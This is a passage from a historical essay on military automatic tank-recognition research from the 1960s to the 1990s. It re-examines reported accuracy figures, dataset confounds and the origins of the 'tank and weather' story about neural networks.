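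An example with a single filter shows what this kind of learning does. Suppose a tank picture has a count of 40, a background picture has a count of 70, and a positive sum means "tank". The first correction, for the tank, adds each value to its weight, so the first 40 weights become +1 and the other 60 become −1. The background picture then has a sum of 40 − 30 + 30 = 40, and the machine wrongly classifies it as a tank. The second correction subtracts the background's values, so the first 40 and last 30 weights return to zero and the 30 in between become −2. The tank picture now has a sum of +60 and the background picture a sum of −60.

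Only the weights between the two counts are left, and the machine has learned that a low count on this filter means a tank. With more pictures, it can learn more complex rules, such as that only counts between 30 and 50 suggest a tank. It then adds up what the ten filters suggest. The procedure doesn't require the counts to be related to the tank itself.

### What the scores mean

The engineers called a test on held-out pictures "generalization" and a test on shifted or turned training pictures "memorization". Generalization tests took more work because the engineers first had to line up all the pictures in a standard direction, so most of their experiments tested memorization. They defended this by saying they wanted to find out whether position and direction affected the error rate, not how low the error rate could go.

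The tank test was a generalization test. The machine had to tell tanks from a background of natural terrain and other man-made objects, and it was right about 88.9 per cent of the tanks and 61.4 per cent of the backgrounds. The engineers gave the overall figure, weighted by the number of pictures of each kind, as 84.3 per cent. They did not give the numbers of pictures, but the three percentages are enough to work out the mix. If p is the share of test pictures with tanks, then

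88.9p + 61.4(1 − p) = 84.3

and p = 22.9 ÷ 27.5, or about 0.83. Roughly five out of every six test pictures showed a tank. A machine that ignored the film and always answered "tank" would therefore have scored about 83 per cent, one point less than the trained machine.

The overall score is a poor measure here because it depends on the mix of tanks and backgrounds. The average of the two class rates, which the mix does not affect, was 75 per cent, compared with 50 for a machine that always gives the same answer. The machine had therefore learned some difference between tanks and backgrounds from the ten counts. But its false-alarm rate was 38.6 per cent. Among 1,000 areas of which 10 contained a tank, it would find about nine of the tanks and also send the interpreter to some 380 empty areas.

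In a related test, the engineers trained the machine on tanks and non-targets, then showed it a second set of tank pictures in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. It recognised 45 of 50, 45 of 52, 45 of 52 and 43 of 52, or 178 of 206 in all. Using a chi-square test, the engineers found no significant difference among the four success rates. The chi-square value was 1.29, and a significant difference would have required a value above 7.8.

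The result supports the claim that the scanner could cope with rotation, but it is weak evidence that the machine could recognise tanks, because every picture in the test showed a tank. A machine that always answered "tank" would have scored 206 out of 206 and passed the chi-square test. The 206 trials also probably used only about 52 different pictures, each shown four times.

The engineers tested a second processor more heavily. It measured how much coarse and fine detail the scanner's signal contained and described each picture with 400 values. The design called for 5,000, but punching that many on paper tape would have taken too long. They reported that, across their experiments with this processor, it correctly classified 362 of 471 targets and 258 of 408 non-targets. The targets here were man-made objects, including roads and buildings as well as tanks, and the non-targets were natural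 terrain.

| Test | Targets right | Backgrounds right | Overall | Overall score if the answer is always "target" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, held-out pictures | 88.9% | 61.4% | 84.3% | about 83% |
| Tanks in four directions | 86.4% | none shown | 86.4% | 100% |
| All targets, second processor | 76.9% | 63.2% | 70.5% | 53.6% |

The bottom row combines results on training photographs and new ones, so it cannot be used to estimate performance on new photographs. Even with the training photographs included, the second processor missed nearly a quarter of the targets and raised false alarms on more than a third of the backgrounds.

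Some of the tests between two kinds of target had more lopsided results. When the machine had to tell runways from orchards, it correctly identified 96.7 per cent of the orchards but only 16.7 per cent of the runways, so it mistook most of the runways for orchards. The engineers' conclusion that automatic equipment could separate significant from insignificant pictures "with a high degree of accuracy" seems too favourable given these results.

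They did understand the trade-off between misses and false alarms, and thought a miss would usually do more harm. A false report of missiles in Cuba would have been embarrassing, they wrote, but missing the real ones "could have been disastrous".

### Where the pictures came from

The held-out test did not show whether the tank pictures differed from the backgrounds in light or film. The engineers obtained their photographs from the Air Force and the Army and sorted them by content. They described no attempt to match the two classes for weather, season, time of day or type of film, and they considered measuring picture quality far beyond the scope of the project. The backgrounds included snow-covered ground, water and shorelines. If few of the tanks stood in snow or beside water, the machine could have classified some pictures correctly by recognising the landscape.

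Another possible confound was that some of the target slides contained opaque edges and what the engineers called "auxiliary information", presumably the markings printed along the film. A slit scanner would respond strongly to a black border. If borders were more common on the tank slides than on the background slides, they would have helped the machine tell the two apart even though they were unrelated to the tanks.

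Overall brightness is a less likely cause. The filters used a version of the ordinary correlation coefficient, which subtracts a signal's average and divides by its spread, so brightening the picture or stretching its contrast leaves the coefficient unchanged. The engineers had adapted the formula to their circuits, but 11 of the filter unit's 31 amplifiers only did this normalising. It would not have removed the effect of shadows, which change the signal's shape as well as its level.

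The engineers also tried to see what the machine was relying on. For each filter, they compared the spread of counts for tanks with the spread for backgrounds. The second and third sine waves separated the two classes best. Another set of reference curves, the Laguerre functions, gave less overlap on average (0.66 compared with 0.76), which suggested that the machine would do better with them. This check can identify a useless filter, but it can't distinguish a filter that responds to the tank from one that responds to the ground around it or the edge of the slide.

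So a confound is possible, but the outcome was unlike that of the tank story. The machine misclassified some of its held-out pictures, and the engineers described no later trial in which it failed on fresh film. They blamed some of its errors on what they called "over-training", now known as overfitting. They had kept correcting the weights until the machine made no mistakes on the training pictures, some of which were very poor examples of a tank or a building. They suspected that fitting those examples had distorted what the machine had learned about typical ones.

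Most of their other complaints were about the supply of photographs. Few of the pictures they received showed military targets, so most of the work used objects such as roads and buildings. They admitted that this left room for doubt about the work's military significance. They wanted several hundred examples of each of several hundred kinds of target. In an appendix on the state of the field, they asked the agencies that owned the film to set up a common database for every company working on target recognition.

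Without a common library of test photographs, they wrote, one firm's device could classify a photograph as an airfield while another firm's device classified it as a bridge, and a sponsor could not compare the two devices. Each company seemed to pick photographs that suited the peculiarities of its own machine, "since good results promote any program". The proposed library would hold indexed rolls of film with many examples of each target under different conditions, including scale, surroundings, season and film quality. They also wanted the machines tested directly against human interpreters, and knew of only two screening experiments that had measured how well people did.

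A library of that sort would have made comparisons fair. It could also have exposed a confound, since a machine would have been shown the same target in summer and winter and on both good and bad film.

### One tank in front of one grove

A small Army and Air Force study from 1970 shows how far researchers could get without that variety. James Rapp of the Army's research centre at Aberdeen, Maryland, and Donald Roberts of the Rome Air Development Center presented it in April at a conference at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and it appears in the U.S. Army Research Office's *Proceedings of the 1970 Army Numerical Analysis Conference* (1971). The next morning's programme lists a talk by Marvin Minsky, who later told the version of the tank story with two rolls of film. The proceedings do not include the text of his talk, and they note that some scheduled speakers were unable to present.

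Rapp had 11 photographs of one medium tank standing just in front of a thick grove of trees. They were all taken at the same site, and the crew turned the tank by 30 degrees between pictures. The photographs must have been taken from the side rather than from straight above, since the wheels were visible and the trees were behind the tank. Rapp cut small squares out of the digitized pictures, each covering about a metre and a half of the tank. He collected 70 squares of tank, which he divided into turrets, wheels and ends, and 64 squares of trees and foreground.

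He then described each square with 27 numbers based on geometrical moments, which summarise how light and dark are spread out around the centre. The basic formula is

M = Σ (x − x̄)^i (y − ȳ)^j D(x, y)

where x̄ and ȳ mark the centre of the pattern, i and j are whole numbers from 0 to 4, and D is the reading at each point divided by the sum of all the readings. For a row of three cells with readings of 8, 4 and 8, the values of D are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With i = 2 and the cells at −1, 0 and 1, the moment is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8.

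Halving every reading leaves the moment at 0.8, because the division in its formula cancels the change. Rapp therefore believed that scene brightness and exposure time did not affect his features. But adding 4 to every reading gives 12, 8 and 12, and the moment drops to 0.75. A Laplacian does the opposite, cancelling addition but not multiplication. Rapp described his readings as densities, and a longer exposure adds to a film's density instead of multiplying it. If he meant density in the photographer's sense, a difference in exposure could still have affected his results.

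Individually, the 27 features did only moderately well. Rapp set the best threshold for each feature and averaged its success rates on tanks and background, so that an uneven mix of pictures could not inflate the score. Scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and the best feature used squares that Rapp had first processed to bring out their edges.

At Rome, Roberts used all 27 features together. He calculated weights for each pair of subclasses, such as wheels and trees, with Fisher's formula, which Philco's classifier probably also used. On the unprocessed squares, the combined classifier made one mistake in telling tank from background, a success rate of 99.2 per cent. It did worse on squares processed with a Laplacian, and Roberts concluded that this processing had removed much useful information. Some of that information was probably broad shading across the square, which a moment measures but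 a Laplacian removes.

The score of 99.2 per cent comes from the samples that Roberts used to calculate the weights. He had too few to set any aside, called the results preliminary and hoped for more pictures to test the design on. Reusing the samples matters a great deal when there are so many features. There were 41 squares showing either the ends of the tank or trees. If 41 typical samples with 27 features each were randomly labelled as two groups, some set of weights could separate the groups without error about 99 per cent of the time. Fisher's formula does not always find such weights, and Roberts did see clear gaps between most of the classes in his plots, though he drew those plots from the same samples.

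The choice of backgrounds added a possible confound. Rapp took tank squares from all 11 photographs but, because they all showed the same trees and foreground, took every background square from just one. If the sun moved or the exposure changed while the crew was turning the tank, most of the tank squares differed from the background squares in light as well as in content. He could have avoided this by taking some background from each photograph. Testing whether the classifier could distinguish tanks from trees would still have required photographs from another place or another day.

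## Expert surveys and the DARPA Neural Network Study of 1988

By the mid-1980s most researchers trying to make machines find tanks were using infrared images instead of photographs. Neural networks, the descendants of Rosenblatt's perceptrons, had become popular again. In 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for long-range military research in the United States, commissioned a national study of them. The study surveyed work done elsewhere and ran no tank experiment of its own. It described three systems for tanks or other vehicles at length, none of which had learned from pictures labelled "tank" and "no tank".

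### From photographs to infrared

Bir Bhanu's *Automatic Target Recognition* (1986) surveyed the field when it was about 25 years old. Lundahl's staff had wanted help for their interpreters, but automatic target recognition (ATR) systems were now meant to take people out of the process, because a system with a person in it was generally slow, unreliable and vulnerable. Bhanu's examples included cruise missiles, a small pilotless aircraft called Aquila, and an infrared system that helped pilots fly low at night.

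Most of the work used forward-looking infrared sensors, which form an image from the heat that objects give off. These images usually have high contrast and few shadows, so a network has fewer shadow edges from which to learn the weather. But weather still affects an infrared image, because sunshine warms the ground and rain cools it. A tank that has just been driven is also hotter than one that has stood in a field overnight.

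A common way to find possible targets was the double-window filter, which compares the average reading in a small window with the average in a larger window around it. If a tank averages 140 and the ground around it 100, the difference is 40. As with Philco's Laplacian, raising every reading by the same amount has no effect. But if the afternoon sun warms only the ground, until it also averages 140, the difference is zero and the filter does not detect the tank. If the ground gets hotter still, the tank appears as a dark spot instead of a bright one. Bhanu noted that most detection methods could be adapted to look for either. The designer also had to know the target's distance to set the window sizes, and an infrared sensor that only receives heat does not measure distance.

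The next step was to separate the target from its background. One method, "superslice", tried several thresholds and kept the one whose outlines best matched the edges in the image. It had trouble with targets that were partly hot and partly cold. The system then measured the outlined object, often using moments, as Rapp had with his tank in 1970, and passed the measurements to a classifier. Many groups used the nearest-neighbour method, which compares a new object with stored examples and gives it the most common label among the closest few. Others used weighted sums and thresholds.

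### Good scores on few images

Researchers had reported good classification scores but, according to Bhanu, they had tested their methods on a "very limited data set". In practice the systems had been only partly successful and had raised too many false alarms. He blamed this partly on targets whose appearance varied, other objects of the same shape, and partly hidden targets. The classification studies generally included no statistical analysis of performance. He also cited a study that used 51 images to rank methods for separating targets from their backgrounds.

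He wrote that changing weather could cause substantial variation even within a small area, and that the usual systems could hardly adapt to it. He wanted systems that could learn from their surroundings and use context.

He also asked whether a collection of test images was representative, independent and large enough. The photographs in the tank story could be independent and numerous enough without being representative. Bhanu described the evaluation of target recognition methods as still "in its infancy".

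### Training more than one layer

The Philco group had calculated its weights partly because it had no dependable way to train several layers at once. By the late 1980s researchers had a method for this, called backpropagation. In *Neural-Network Technology and Its Applications* (1988), Michael Roth explained it as an extension of the rule Widrow and Hoff had developed for a single layer. Roth was a physicist at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which does much of its work for the Navy.

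The method replaces the sharp yes or no of a threshold unit with an output that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This makes it possible to calculate how much a small change in any weight, in any layer, would change the final error. The error E is the average of (y − d)², where y is the network's output and d is the desired output. Each weight w then changes by

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows.

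The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. Suppose the input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0.5, the weight from there to the output unit is 1, and each unit turns its sum u into 1/(1 + e^−u). The hidden unit gives 0.62 and the output unit 0.65. If the picture shows a tank, the output should be 1. The error changes at a rate of −0.099 with respect to the second weight and, calculated back through the output unit, −0.037 with respect to the first. With ε set to 1, the weights become 1.099 and 0.537, and the output rises to 0.67. Training the whole network takes thousands of such steps on many pictures.

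Hidden layers let a network represent far more complicated rules than a single threshold unit can, and so distinguish two sets of pictures by more complicated differences, whether or not those differences are related to the target. Roth reported that training slowed badly in networks with more than a few thousand connections. He also mentioned a worry that people could check a network's solution only by trying it out, though researchers were working on other ways.

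### Five months of presentations

In the summer of 1987, about 2,000 people attended a conference on neural networks in San Diego. Jasper Lupo of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office asked a group of advisers to plan a neural network initiative, and their call for position papers drew almost 300 replies. The armed services were starting projects, Europe and Japan were announcing national programs, and experts disagreed about whether neural networks were the start of a new era or a repetition of old promises. One of the advisers suggested a national study. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) is the study's final report.

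The study ran from 8 October 1987 to 26 February 1988 under Bernard Widrow of Stanford. Five panels looked at the state of the technology, its theory, simulation tools, applications and new hardware. A sixth drew up a program plan for DARPA. Panel members met almost daily and heard about 250 presentations. Marvin Minsky gave one on 20 October 1987, listed as "Progress in Neural Networks?", but the list doesn't include what he said.

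The physicist Richard Feynman, who died shortly before the study ended, spent half a day with the applications panel. He asked what use neural networks were, how anyone knew, what other techniques could do the same job, and how well those techniques worked. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, people repeated these questions throughout the study.

Many of the people who had to answer the study's questions were judging their own field. One of the 11 applications the panel featured was Widrow's network for balancing a broom on a moving cart. Another came from Hughes Aircraft, where the panel's chairman worked, and a third from Lincoln Laboratory, which managed the study. The developers described their own systems, so the scores came from them, not from tests by the panel.

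### The tanks in the study

The applications panel heard 55 speakers describe 77 applications. Vision applications were by far the largest group, and most of them had got no further than simulations with made-up data. Speakers from the Army's Night Vision Laboratory and the Air Force Institute of Technology were among those who presented work on targets or laser-radar images.

The Hughes system is the closest to a test on tanks. It looked for targets in infrared images using a "parameter network", in which pieces of evidence such as edges and corners support the objects they would fit. Suppose a tank's outline has 20 short edges and something hides six of them. The other 14 still support "tank", and if no other object has support from more than eight edges, the network chooses the tank. Hughes compared it with a conventional system that reduced the picture to a silhouette and measured its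 shape, so a gap in the silhouette could spoil all the measurements.

M. Oyster of Hughes laid solid bars over an infrared image of a tank. The neural network still recognised the tank, but the conventional system did not. In a larger comparison, using images without hidden targets, the network had a "20% higher probability of recognition". Oyster called the collection of images large but did not give the number of images or either system's success rate. If the conventional system recognised 50 targets in 100, the network might have recognised 60 or 70, depending on whether he meant a relative increase of 20% or 20 percentage points. He also gave no false-alarm rates, so the network may have found more targets only because it labelled more things as targets.

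This network could not have made the mistake in the tank story, because people decided in advance which edges and corners should count as evidence for which object. The panel's summary grouped it with systems that learn from labelled examples, but Oyster wrote that parameter networks "do not employ learning". He thought it impractical for a network to learn all the necessary steps, because the training would take too long.

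The second system worked on a scene like the one in the tank story, a tank behind trees. Stephen Grossberg of Boston University had designed a network, modelled on human vision, that joins up broken outlines. Given a laser-radar image in which two trees and other noise hid parts of a tank, it filled in the missing boundaries. The simulation had 400,000 units and 17 million connections, and it ran slowly. Its rules for joining edges were built in, not learned from training pictures. It produced a cleaner outline, but another system would have to identify the object as a tank. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported only this one image and gave no success rate.

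Lincoln Laboratory's own vehicle classifier did learn, though without labels. Murali Menon used the neocognitron, a network designed by Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, in which small groups of units detect the same feature at every position in the picture. Menon trained a simulation of it on three line drawings of vehicles, each on a 128-by-128 grid. After the simulation had processed each drawing 20 times, each produced its strongest response in a different output unit.

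This shows that the network could tell three drawings apart. Menon did not report a test on other drawings of the same vehicles or on photographs. He wrote that the effect of noise and the network's ability to handle many patterns still had to be tested. At that resolution, classifying a few patterns took many hours of computer time.

The best-tested target recogniser in the study worked with sound. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from those of a rock. They represented each echo as 60 numbers, each giving the strength of the sound in one frequency band. They trained the network by backpropagation on 104 echoes in about 30,000 trials, or nearly 290 per echo. It correctly classified 90 per cent of another 104 echoes, about as well as trained people and conventional classifiers did.

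A score of 90 per cent on 104 echoes is compatible with a true rate between about 83 and 95 per cent. A larger uncertainty is how many objects produced the echoes. The study's overview mentions "an undersea rock and cylinder", while the applications panel wrote of rocks and cylinders in the plural. If there was only one of each, the held-out test showed that the network could recognise those two objects again, but it provided little evidence about other rocks. The same limit applies to Rapp's single tank.

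The tank story does not appear in the study's overview or in the applications panel's chapters. The featured descriptions also do not include an experiment that could have given rise to it, in which a network learned from labelled photographs with and without tanks.

### Real pictures and toy problems

The applications panel wrote that it was easy to invent a "toy" problem on which a network would do very well, while real data often had "subtle quirks" that got in the way. Made-up data could also bias a result by leaving out the variety in real data. The panel warned that even experienced researchers could get carried away by a promising first experiment, and that there was no general way to find hidden problems in advance, apart from the experience of researchers and reviewers.

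The panel also told researchers to be wary of networks with vastly more weights than pictures to train or test them. The version of the sonar network with 12 hidden units had 744 connections and 104 training echoes, or about seven connections per echo.

Another warning was that a network has little built-in information about pictures before training. If every point of a 100-by-100 picture is connected to every unit in the first layer, the wiring doesn't indicate which points are next to each other. An engineer could scramble the connections before training started, and the network could learn just as well. So nothing built into the network makes it treat a tank on the left of the picture as the same thing as a tank on the right.

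A pattern in a picture of 10,000 points can be shifted in 10,000 ways if whatever leaves one side comes back on the other. These shifts are a tiny fraction of all the ways to rearrange the points, a number with more than 35,000 digits. The panel thought that a network might need examples of both acceptable and unacceptable rearrangements, and that the training could outlast the universe. This is a worst case, since a network may learn a rule from far fewer examples than the rule covers. But it explains why the panel preferred designs like the neocognitron, which is built to look for the same feature everywhere in the picture.

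These warnings are mostly about networks that do well on artificial data and then fail on real data. In the tank story the data are real, and a quirk in them, the weather, helps the network in the first test. So the panel's general advice to use pictures from real situations would not have prevented that mistake.

Its proposal for shared data might have done more. The panel wanted image libraries, standard test problems, and agreed ways of reporting results and comparing methods. Engineers had asked in 1966 for a common library of target photographs, and the panel's request suggests that 22 years later researchers still lacked one that met the need. Such a library can expose a confound only if its pictures vary. If all the tanks in it were photographed under cloud, every laboratory's network could learn the same wrong rule, and the laboratories would get results that agreed.

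The panel answered Feynman's third question by saying that few people had rigorously compared neural networks with other methods. In one such comparison, a network for recognising vowels made as many errors as the best conventional classifier.

### Enthusiasm, hype and hardware

Lupo gave his personal view in the foreword that neural networks would "provide the next major advance in computing technology". Widrow was more guarded in his overview. He thought the work was good and serious, but wrote that hype and extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over it, and that the field still had to show it could solve important problems in a unique and superior way. The rest of the study was closer to Widrow's position. It predicted that neural networks would find a niche alongside other methods, but did not conclude that training a network would save time over ordinary programming, because nobody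 knew how long training would take on large, real problems.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory concluded that neural networks offered important new ways of computing, that research had matured greatly since the perceptron, and that there had been significant demonstrations in vision, speech, signal processing and robotics. It thought it was time for DARPA to look at the subject again. According to the study's history of the field, DARPA had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert showed what a single-layer perceptron could not do. The history calls 1960 to 1980 the "wilderness years", and its chart of those decades lists theoretical advances but omits the photograph-reading machines that the Army, the Air Force and the CIA had paid for.

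The overview listed only four of the 77 applications as being in regular use: a system for judging loan applications, a monitor for a light-bulb factory, a word recogniser and a device that cleaned up long-distance telephone signals. The applications panel counted only two systems in the field at the start of 1988, partly because the factory monitor was not yet running. None of these systems recognised military targets. The panel also rated its 11 featured applications for value and risk, and the vision projects ranked highest on both.

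The DARPA Neural Network Study put much of the blame on computers. Existing machines could process about 10 million connections a second, compared with an estimated billion in a fly, and without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". However, the study's own charts show that existing machines could easily handle the current applications. The study attributed this to researchers without funding, who had kept their networks small enough for cheap personal computers. That may be right, but the case for faster hardware then depended on what large networks might do, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

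The applications panel recommended developing new learning methods and concentrating on vision, speech and robotics. One of its first goals was a system that could reliably divide a scene into separate objects in real time. DARPA followed the study with a neural network program.

### Roth on target recognition

In 1990, Roth's *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition* listed much the same difficulties as Bhanu had four years earlier. Target recognition systems still raised too many false alarms, because targets and backgrounds varied so much with lighting and angle of view. Ground targets were also often hidden behind one another or behind something in the landscape. The systems still needed substantial development before they could be used in operations.

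Roth shared the DARPA study's expectation that neural networks would help and its view that they needed special hardware. He had more confidence in learning than the study expressed. He argued that training a network on examples would save people the enormous amount of time it took to write rules about targets and their surroundings, and that the system could keep improving afterwards. Oyster had thought learning irrelevant to target recognition.

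Some of Roth's evidence came from a simulated radar. Radar operators normally set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but this hides weak targets. In the simulation, which Roth had described in 1988, the threshold was low enough for 2 per cent of empty cells to raise a false alarm, and a real target still showed up in only 10 per cent of the cells it passed through. A single scan would be almost useless, but over 50 scans, for example, a real target's path would contain about five detections and an empty path about one. Roth used a network that strengthened detections lying along possible paths and suppressed the rest. After some repetitions, only the two simulated targets remained. The gain was equivalent to making the signal about 16 times as strong relative to the noise. Like most of the vision work in the DARPA study, however, this result came from artificial data.

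Roth proposed coping with changes in lighting by working from an object's three-dimensional shape, which stays the same in sun and shade. His laboratory was trying to recover the shape of model ships from pairs of images taken from slightly different angles. Early results gave depth only at scattered points along the edges. A recogniser that used only shape could not learn to sort pictures by weather, though it might still learn some other difference between two sets of pictures, such as the shape of the ground.

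Roth also suggested examining a network's weights after training to see which features had contributed to its decisions, so that researchers could remove the others. The engineers of 1966 had made a similar check on their ten filters. If one of the inputs were the picture's average brightness, large weights on it would be a clear warning. But when the inputs are the separate points of an image, brightness has no weight of its own, because its influence is spread over thousands of connections.

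## Neural networks tested on tanks and other vehicles, 1988 to the 1990s

While the DARPA study was gathering other people's results, researchers at an Air Force college and at Lincoln Laboratory were testing neural networks on pictures of military vehicles. The best-documented of these tests used only 40 pictures. Between 1995 and 1997, DARPA and the Air Force collected thousands of radar images. Later experiments with these images showed that a network can identify most of the vehicles by the ground around them.

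### What backpropagation added

In the 1960s, engineers usually fixed the first stage of a machine before training began, as with the Mark I's random wiring and the ten filters of 1966. The Philco group calculated weights for its first stage, but one block at a time, as though each block had to distinguish tanks from background on its own. Backpropagation trains the first layer together with the later layers.

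Infrared images show why this matters. As Dan Dudgeon and Richard Lacoss pointed out in a 1993 overview in the Lincoln Laboratory Journal, a tank can be hotter or colder than its background. Suppose the input is the difference between the two: +40 for a hot tank, −40 for a cold one and 0 for empty ground. A single threshold unit with weight w and threshold t would have to satisfy

40w > t and −40w > t

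Adding the two conditions gives 0 > 2t, so t must be negative, but then the unit also outputs yes for empty ground, whose sum is 0. Two hidden units solve the problem if one responds to differences above 20 and the other to differences below −20, and the output unit gives yes when either responds. An engineer in 1962 could have built that pair by hand after realising that both cases occurred. Backpropagation can find the pair from labelled examples, but it can just as easily produce a hidden unit that responds to a shadow or a patch of snow, if that lowers the error on the training pictures.

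The weather affects each sensor differently. A photograph records reflected sunlight, so a passing cloud changes it at once. In an infrared image, the sun's effect builds up over hours and lasts after dark. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes from a stretch of the flight into one detailed image. It works at night and through cloud, and its shadows point away from the aircraft wherever the sun is. A network trained on radar images therefore can't learn to tell sunny days from cloudy ones by the light. It could still learn to tell one field from another, because the height, density and water content of the plants affect the echo.

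### Tanks, trucks and jeeps

About twenty people worked on neural networks at the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) in 1988, with money from the Rome Air Development Center, which had also helped with the Mark I. *1988 AFIT Neural Network Research*, by Rogers and Kabrisky, describes networks that classified tanks, trucks, jeeps and tanker trucks. The data came from infrared images and sensors that measured distance and motion. The group separated each object from its surroundings and turned it into a list of measurements, which they then gave to the network.

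The main aim was to speed up training. Ordinary backpropagation uses only the slope of the error. AFIT used an approximation to Newton's method, which also takes account of how quickly the slope is changing:

Δw = −E′ / E″

where E′ is the slope and E″ is the curvature. If the error is 2(w − 3)² and the weight starts at 0, the slope is −12 and the curvature is 4. Newton's method moves the weight by 3, straight to the best value. An ordinary step with ε set to 0.1 moves it by 1.2. In a real network the error surface is less regular and thousands of weights change together, so even Newton's method needs many steps.

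The group compared its method with ordinary backpropagation and with a Bayesian classifier, which uses sample statistics to find the most probable class. It also compared another network with the nearest-neighbour method. Rogers and Kabrisky reported that their speech recogniser identified up to 99 per cent of isolated spoken digits, but they gave no scores for the vehicles. They also did not say how many vehicle images they used or how they separated training from testing, and they did not mention a trial on new terrain or in different weather. Cutting out the objects first would have removed most of the landscape from the network's input, but the sun could still have warmed the vehicles and changed the measurements.

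### Eighteen pictures for training and 22 for testing

A test at Lincoln Laboratory is much better documented. Harvey, DiCaprio and Heinemann (1992) described a general vision system modelled on human sight in *Neural Network Architectures for General Image Recognition*. They worked on the system from February 1989 to January 1990 and tested it on military vehicles and cells from Pap smears.

The vehicle pictures came from a television camera 700 metres away, with trees and rolling hills in the background. Of the 40 pictures, 20 showed an M48A5 tank, 16 an M110 self-propelled howitzer and four an M113 armoured personnel carrier, at angles from front-on to end-on. A heading in the report gives the total as 56, but the counts beneath it add up to 40. The researchers centred a window of 42 by 42 points on each vehicle by hand.

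The system divided the window into boxes of 7 by 7 points and checked each box for edges in four directions. It added four numbers for the general shape and one for size, for a total of about 150 numbers per picture. The researchers had designed the first layer, the edge detectors, on artificial patterns by randomly changing the weights and keeping the best version. Only the final classifier, a network called ART-2, learned from the vehicle pictures. It stored examples and compared each new picture with them.

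ART-2 compares two lists of numbers by treating them as arrows and measuring the angle between them. If every number in one list is double the number in the other, the angle is zero. Readings of 8, 4, 8 and 8, 3, 7 are 5.2 degrees apart. Harvey and colleagues trained the system on ten tank pictures and eight howitzer pictures, and it stored each one as a separate example. In testing, a picture could match a stored example only if the angle between them was within 4.4 degrees. The other ten tank pictures and eight howitzer pictures all matched the right kind of vehicle. The four pictures of a personnel carrier, which had not been in the training set, matched nothing. The researchers counted this as correct, so the system made no errors on the 22 test pictures.

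If the true error rate is p and the pictures are independent, the chance of 22 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)²². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/22) ≈ 0.13

The error-free result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 13 per cent. The limit is 26 per cent for the ten tanks alone, and 53 per cent for the four personnel carriers, which were the only test of how the system treated an unfamiliar vehicle. An error-free test would need 299 pictures to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. The pictures were also probably not independent. Harvey and colleagues wrote of "a M48A5 tank", which suggests they may have used one tank turned to different angles.

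They called the results preliminary because there were so few pictures, and wrote that measuring error rates below a few per cent would take "massive testing". They also pointed out that centring the vehicles by hand made the score an upper bound, because a complete system would make further errors in finding them.

The calculation applies only to more pictures of the same sort. All the test pictures came from the same small collection as the training pictures, and the window included plenty of background. A vehicle seen end-on might measure 20 points each way, less than a quarter of the window. If the tank had stood in front of trees and the howitzer in front of open hillside, edges in the background could have helped to tell them apart. The researchers considered the system robust to background clutter, but checking this would have required a test at another site. They later trained it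 on television pictures and tested it on laser-radar images, and vice versa, and reported that the results generally supported the earlier ones. A rule based on the light in the television pictures would probably have failed when the sensor changed.

The vehicle test was sounder than the test on cells, which also ended without errors. In the cell test, the researchers trained the system on four images and tested it on the other 152. They then moved some of the misclassified images into the training set, and repeated the process until the system got all the remaining images right. By then, 118 images were in the training set and 38 were left for testing. The final result can't be used as an error rate, because the researchers had moved the failures out of the test set. The 156 images also showed only 39 cells, each in four orientations, so the same cell could appear in both sets.

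The vehicle test looks a little like the first half of the tank story because it had trees, tanks and a perfect score on held-back pictures. It differs in that every picture contained a vehicle, so the system was not learning to tell tanks from empty woodland.

### Radar at Lincoln Laboratory

Lincoln Laboratory had far more data from its airborne radar, including images of the countryside around Stockbridge, New York, and a large database of military targets. The Stockbridge images supplied clutter, the radar term for everything in a scene that is not a target.

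Novak and colleagues (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, used target and clutter images in which each point covered about a foot of ground. Their recogniser, which was not a neural network, first picked out bright spots, then rejected natural objects such as trees, and finally rejected man-made clutter such as buildings and sorted the targets into vehicle types. The brightness threshold had to be low to catch most of the targets, so it let through a great many false alarms. The later stages cut these by a factor of 100.

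If the target images came from somewhere other than Stockbridge, the ground could in principle have helped to separate targets from clutter. The laboratory did detect a problem caused by changes in viewing angle. In the same issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Verbout, Irving and Hanes reported that a classifier based on stored radar images did surprisingly badly on some types of target because the radar had viewed the new vehicle and the best-matching stored one from different positions. They corrected for this with three-dimensional information about the targets.

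A neighbouring group, Waxman, Seibert and colleagues, did use neural networks. Their paper *Neural Systems for Automatic Target Learning and Recognition* describes a system they first built for camera images of three model aircraft moving against textured backgrounds, then adapted to military vehicles in radar images. The aircraft version used motion and contrast to separate the object from its background, and kept only features such as sharp corners in its outline. It recorded each feature's direction from the object's centre and the logarithm of its distance. Doubling the object's size adds the same amount to every logarithm, and turning the object adds the same angle to every direction, so either change only shifts the pattern. The 1966 slit scanner had handled position and rotation in a broadly similar way.

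The system then grouped similar views without labels and built up evidence over a sequence of images. Because it discarded the background and illumination before any learning, the network was less likely to pick up a confound. Dudgeon and Lacoss still thought it was a challenge for neural networks to perform well over the full range of targets and backgrounds with limited training data.

### A public collection of radar images

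Some funders later became less interested in neural networks, as Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) reported, but the military kept collecting radar images. The best-known collection came from a DARPA and Air Force program, Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR). *Automatic Target Recognition Using HNeT* (English, 2001) listed three rounds of collection, at Huntsville in autumn 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base in autumn 1996 and spring 1997.

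The public part contains about 20,000 images of ten types of vehicle from the former Soviet Union, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The radar imaged the vehicles from all sides, in steps of about one degree, and from several depression angles (the angle at which the radar pointed down). Each image has one vehicle in the middle, surrounded by flat grassland.

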